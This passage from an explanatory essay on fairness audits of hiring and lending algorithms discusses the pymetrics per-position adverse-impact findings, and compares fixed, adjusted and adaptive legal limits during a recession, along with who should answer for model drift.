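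Comparing many groups makes false failures much more common. The federal form has seven categories of race and ethnicity, so combining them with sex gives 14 groups. Suppose a tool selects 50% of every group and the auditor has 100 people from each. The lowest measured rate will be about 0.71 of the highest on average, although the tool treats every group alike. New York sets no standard for statistical significance, so an employer there could publish that figure with nothing to indicate that it is noise. (The auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which removes only the smallest ones.)

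### Hiring tools that pass overall and fail job by job

Bommasani and colleagues obtained about 4.2 million applications that algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics, had screened between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its own database. Employers were unlikely to consider applicants the model didn't recommend.

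In earlier research, pymetrics pooled all the applications and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US rules. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data, but a different one when they tested each position separately.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions together | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Ratio to the highest rate | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
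| Positions with enough data to test | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Share of those with adverse impact against the group | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The positions with adverse impact were popular, receiving 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the tools had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most selected group for each job, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Even grouping the jobs by occupation hid nearly all of the adverse impact. The grouped ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

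In the last row of the table, Bommasani and colleagues use a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. Without it, the figure for Black applicants would be 17.6%. They may well have missed some cases, because only about 40% of applicants reported their race and a position needed at least 30 who did to be included. They also can't say whether a less discriminatory model was available, or how well the recommendations predicted success in the job.

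The vendor, pymetrics, tried to remove adverse impact from each model before using it, and outside researchers who inspected seven models found that the company had constrained them to avoid it during training. Some models still had adverse impact in use. One plausible reason is distribution shift, meaning that the people who apply for a particular job differ from the employees and random profiles used to build its model. The study doesn't test this, and it reports only one result per position for the whole period, so it can't show whether gaps existed from the first day or opened later.

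Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors test each position separately, as US hiring guidelines already envisage. New York's official guidance allows an auditor to combine data from several employers even if they hired for different kinds of job. Separate tests would catch more real gaps, but each would cover fewer applicants, so its result would be noisier.

### Five kinds of limit in one recession

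A legislator who wanted a limit that still works when the economy changes could choose among several designs, and the earlier lending example is a useful way to test them. In that example, a recession lowers group B's repayment rate from 50% to 30%, while the lender keeps approving 80% of people who would repay and 20% of those who would default. The lender still approves 50% of group A but only 38% of group B, so the impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.76.

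| Design | Before the recession | After the recession | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number: the impact ratio must be at least 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.76 | Fails |
| Adjusted number: the ratio divided by the ratio of repayment rates must be at least 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.27 | Passes |
| Band: fails only if the whole 95% interval is below 0.80 (300 people per group) | 0.85 to 1.17 | 0.63 to 0.91 | Undecided |
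| Duty to re-measure if a group's approval rate moves by 5 points | No change | Down 12 points | New audit |
| Comparison with the least discriminatory workable alternative | No better model known | Depends on the alternatives | Switch if there is one |

The lender could get back to the fixed limit of 0.80 by approving 40 of every 100 applicants in group B instead of 38. Only 6 of the 62 it now refuses would repay, so it would have to choose the extra two well to avoid bad loans. It could instead approve fewer people in group A, but that would help nobody in group B.

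A fixed ratio is also harder to meet when a lender becomes more cautious with everyone. The imaginary lender at the start approved 78% of one group and 66% of the other, a ratio of 0.85. If both rates fell by 20 percentage points, the ratio would be 46 over 58, or 0.79, and the lender would fail even though the gap would still be 12 points.

**The adjusted number.** Biswas and Mukherjee's proportional equality, described earlier, can serve as a legal limit:

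adjusted ratio = (B's approval rate ÷ A's approval rate) ÷ (B's repayment rate ÷ A's repayment rate)

After the recession this is 0.76 ÷ 0.60, or 1.27. The lender could cut group B's approval rate from 38% to 24% and still pass. A stricter version would compare group B's approval rate with the 38% that the lender's old error rates would produce at the new repayment rate. Under an 80% limit, the approval rate could then fall only to about 30%.

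Adjustment can also reveal unfairness that a fixed number misses. Suppose the economy improves and 70% of group B would now repay, but the model has got worse at recognising good borrowers in that group and approves only 60% of them. It still approves 20% of those who would default, so it approves 48% of group B overall. The plain ratio is 0.96, which looks close to parity, but the adjusted ratio is 0.69.

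The main difficulty is measuring the repayment rate, which the lender learns late and only for people it lent to. Also, if a limit is adjusted for a flawed outcome, the limit will be flawed too. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Less money had been spent on Black patients with comparable illnesses, so the algorithm underestimated how sick they were. Predicting need more directly would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. A limit adjusted for average cost would have allowed much of that gap.

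A regulator could find a violation only when the whole confidence interval for the ratio lies below 0.80, clear the lender only when the whole interval lies above it, and require more data otherwise. This mostly protects lenders from findings caused by chance, but it also protects lenders whose true ratio is below 0.80. With 300 people per group and a true ratio of 0.76, the regulator would find a violation only about 8% of the time. Raising that to 80% would require about 7,800 people per group.

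The rule therefore has to specify who bears the burden of proof. If lenders had to prove that their ratio was above 0.80, a lender whose true approval rate was 50% for both groups would succeed about 78% of the time with 300 people per group, but only about 35% of the time with 100. Small lenders would often fail to prove compliance even if they approved both groups at the same rate.

**A duty to re-measure** changes when the audit happens and leaves the limit to some other rule. If group B's repayment rate falls two months after a yearly audit, the change goes unexamined for ten more months under a fixed schedule. A rule that lets such a change trigger an audit could move the next one up to the following quarter.

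The choice of trigger affects both how often audits are run needlessly and how often real changes are missed. Suppose the lender gets 300 applications a quarter from group B and must run a new audit whenever the group's approval rate moves by 5 points from one quarter to the next. Chance alone will set off an audit in about 22% of quarters. With a 10-point trigger, that falls to about 1%, but the lender will miss the 12-point drop in the example about three times in ten. The methods for continuous checking described earlier would do better than comparing one quarter with the next. An outside indicator, such as unemployment in the regions where the group lives, would be less noisy and harder for the lender to manipulate, though it wouldn't measure fairness directly.

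Liu proposes a trigger of this kind for property tax. An assessor's office can compute the ratio of assessed value to sale price at any time, separately for cheap and expensive homes, and order a full audit when the two ratios diverge. Liu argues that auditing on a fixed schedule is too slow in a fast market and wasteful in a slow one, but acknowledges that nobody has shown the trigger to work better than a fixed schedule.

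The proposal seems right for property, though the change Liu cites in Cook County's southern suburbs was small enough to be mostly noise. It would be harder to use in credit, where a trigger based on repayment would fire long after the change, and one based on approvals would miss concept shift.

**The least discriminatory workable alternative.** The question here is whether the lender could use another model that serves its purpose as well with a smaller gap. Suppose it tests a model that also considers applicants' bank-account records. The new model treats group A as before. Of every 100 applicants in group B, 30 would repay. The new model approves 27 of them, up from 24, and still approves 14 applicants who would default. Group B's approval rate rises to 41%, the impact ratio rises to 0.82, and the share of group B's loans that go bad falls from 37% to 34%, so the lender has no good reason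 to keep the old model.

If no such model exists, the lender complies with the law even at a ratio of 0.76. That may be the fairest result in a recession, but it depends on how hard the lender has looked for an alternative. It also depends on what counts as workable, because many alternatives will close part of the gap at some cost, and someone has to decide whether a small rise in defaults is acceptable.

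The comparison also needs recent data, because an alternative that was better before the recession may not be better now. The lender may also replace the model before anyone finishes the search, as Upstart did.

### The case for a fixed limit, and against it

The strongest argument for a fixed numerical limit is that a company can plan for it. The lender in the example can work out in advance that it will break the limit if group B's repayment rate falls below a third, and it can look for a better model before that happens. A regulator needs only the decisions and the applicants' groups, so it can check compliance without waiting for outcomes, and nobody has to argue about how much of a gap the economy explains.

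For the same reason, a fixed number is also harder to game in one respect. Under the adjusted limit, the lender has a reason to understate group B's repayment rate. If it reported 25% instead of 30%, its adjusted ratio would rise from 1.27 to 1.52. Under a duty to re-measure, a company that chose its own indicators could choose ones that seldom change.

But a lender can game a fixed limit by changing who applies. Suppose half of group B lives in a region where a factory has closed and only 10% of applicants would now repay, while 50% of the other half would. The lender approves 26% in the first region and 50% in the second, which averages 38%. If group A lives elsewhere and the lender stops taking applications from the first region, its approval rate for group B returns to 50% and its impact ratio to 1. It now lends to 25 of the original 100 people in group B, instead of 38.

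A company can also choose its data. If the true ratio is 0.74 and each group has 300 people, an audit of any single quarter has a 20% chance of passing. A company that could pick the best of three quarters would have about an even chance of passing. A fixed limit therefore needs fixed rules about which period, applicants and jobs the audit covers, and New York has left most of these choices open.

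The argument for adaptive limits is that an impact ratio depends on the model, the applicants and the economy, and the company fully controls only the model. In a recession, a fixed limit can push a lender towards making loans that borrowers can't repay, which may leave the group worse off, as the earlier work on delayed impact showed. A lender can also meet the same limit in a boom even though its model has become worse for good borrowers. An adaptive limit is an attempt to separate these effects.

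A fixed number works better as a reason to investigate than as a final verdict. Traditional disparate-impact law used the four-fifths rule in roughly this way. A ratio of 0.76 could start a case, but the outcome also depended on the business purpose and the alternatives, which a court could judge under the conditions of the time. That procedure was slow and expensive and gave companies less certainty than a number would, but it let courts take account of a recession without a formula for one.

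### Should a company answer for drift it did not cause?

The lender in the example did nothing to lower group B's repayment rate. It would be odd to call the same model lawful in March and discriminatory in September because an employer had closed a factory. The Office of Legal Counsel's causality requirement would probably defeat a claim against the lender, since the disparity appeared only when an outside factor changed. Making companies liable for any gap, whatever its cause, could also pressure them to adopt the quickest fix, which is a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group. US law bars lenders from using race in that way. The Justice Department's main complaint about the EEOC's guidelines was that they created this kind of pressure.

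The opposite view is that the lender is still making the decisions. It chose the model, earns money from it and has the records that would reveal a change, while a rejected applicant sees only their own decision. On this view, the lender should check for changes even if it didn't cause them, just as a building's owner has to inspect a lift for wear.

The causality argument also depends on the comparison. The impact ratio would be 1 without the recession, but it would also be 1 if the lender approved people by coin flip instead of using the model. The gap requires both the recession and the model, so neither is the sole cause. A rule that counted only the recession as the cause would excuse almost any disparity that appeared after a model's launch.

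The two views are easier to reconcile if the law separates causing a gap from leaving it in place. A lender could be blameless for the recession and still have a duty to check its decisions within a reasonable time and to adopt a better model if a workable one exists. A reasonable time would depend on the measure, because a large lender can see a change in approval rates within a quarter but may need a year or more to see a change in error rates. This approach lets the lender comply without treating applicants differently by race. If no better model exists, it would do little for people in group B, who would then need a remedy outside lending law.

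It also matters which company is legally responsible. New York makes the employer responsible for the audit, even if a vendor built the tool and holds the data. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) quotes Sarah Bana, who worked on the Stanford study, as saying that the hiring firm bears the legal risk. But Dunham reports that the judge in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit against a large vendor of hiring software, has ruled that the vendor can count as an employer under federal discrimination law.

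There is a good case for giving vendors some of the responsibility for drift. In the Stanford data, different companies shared 42 of the models. If the applicant pool changes, a shared model may drift at every company that uses it. A single employer may have too few applicants to notice, but the vendor can compare results across all the companies.
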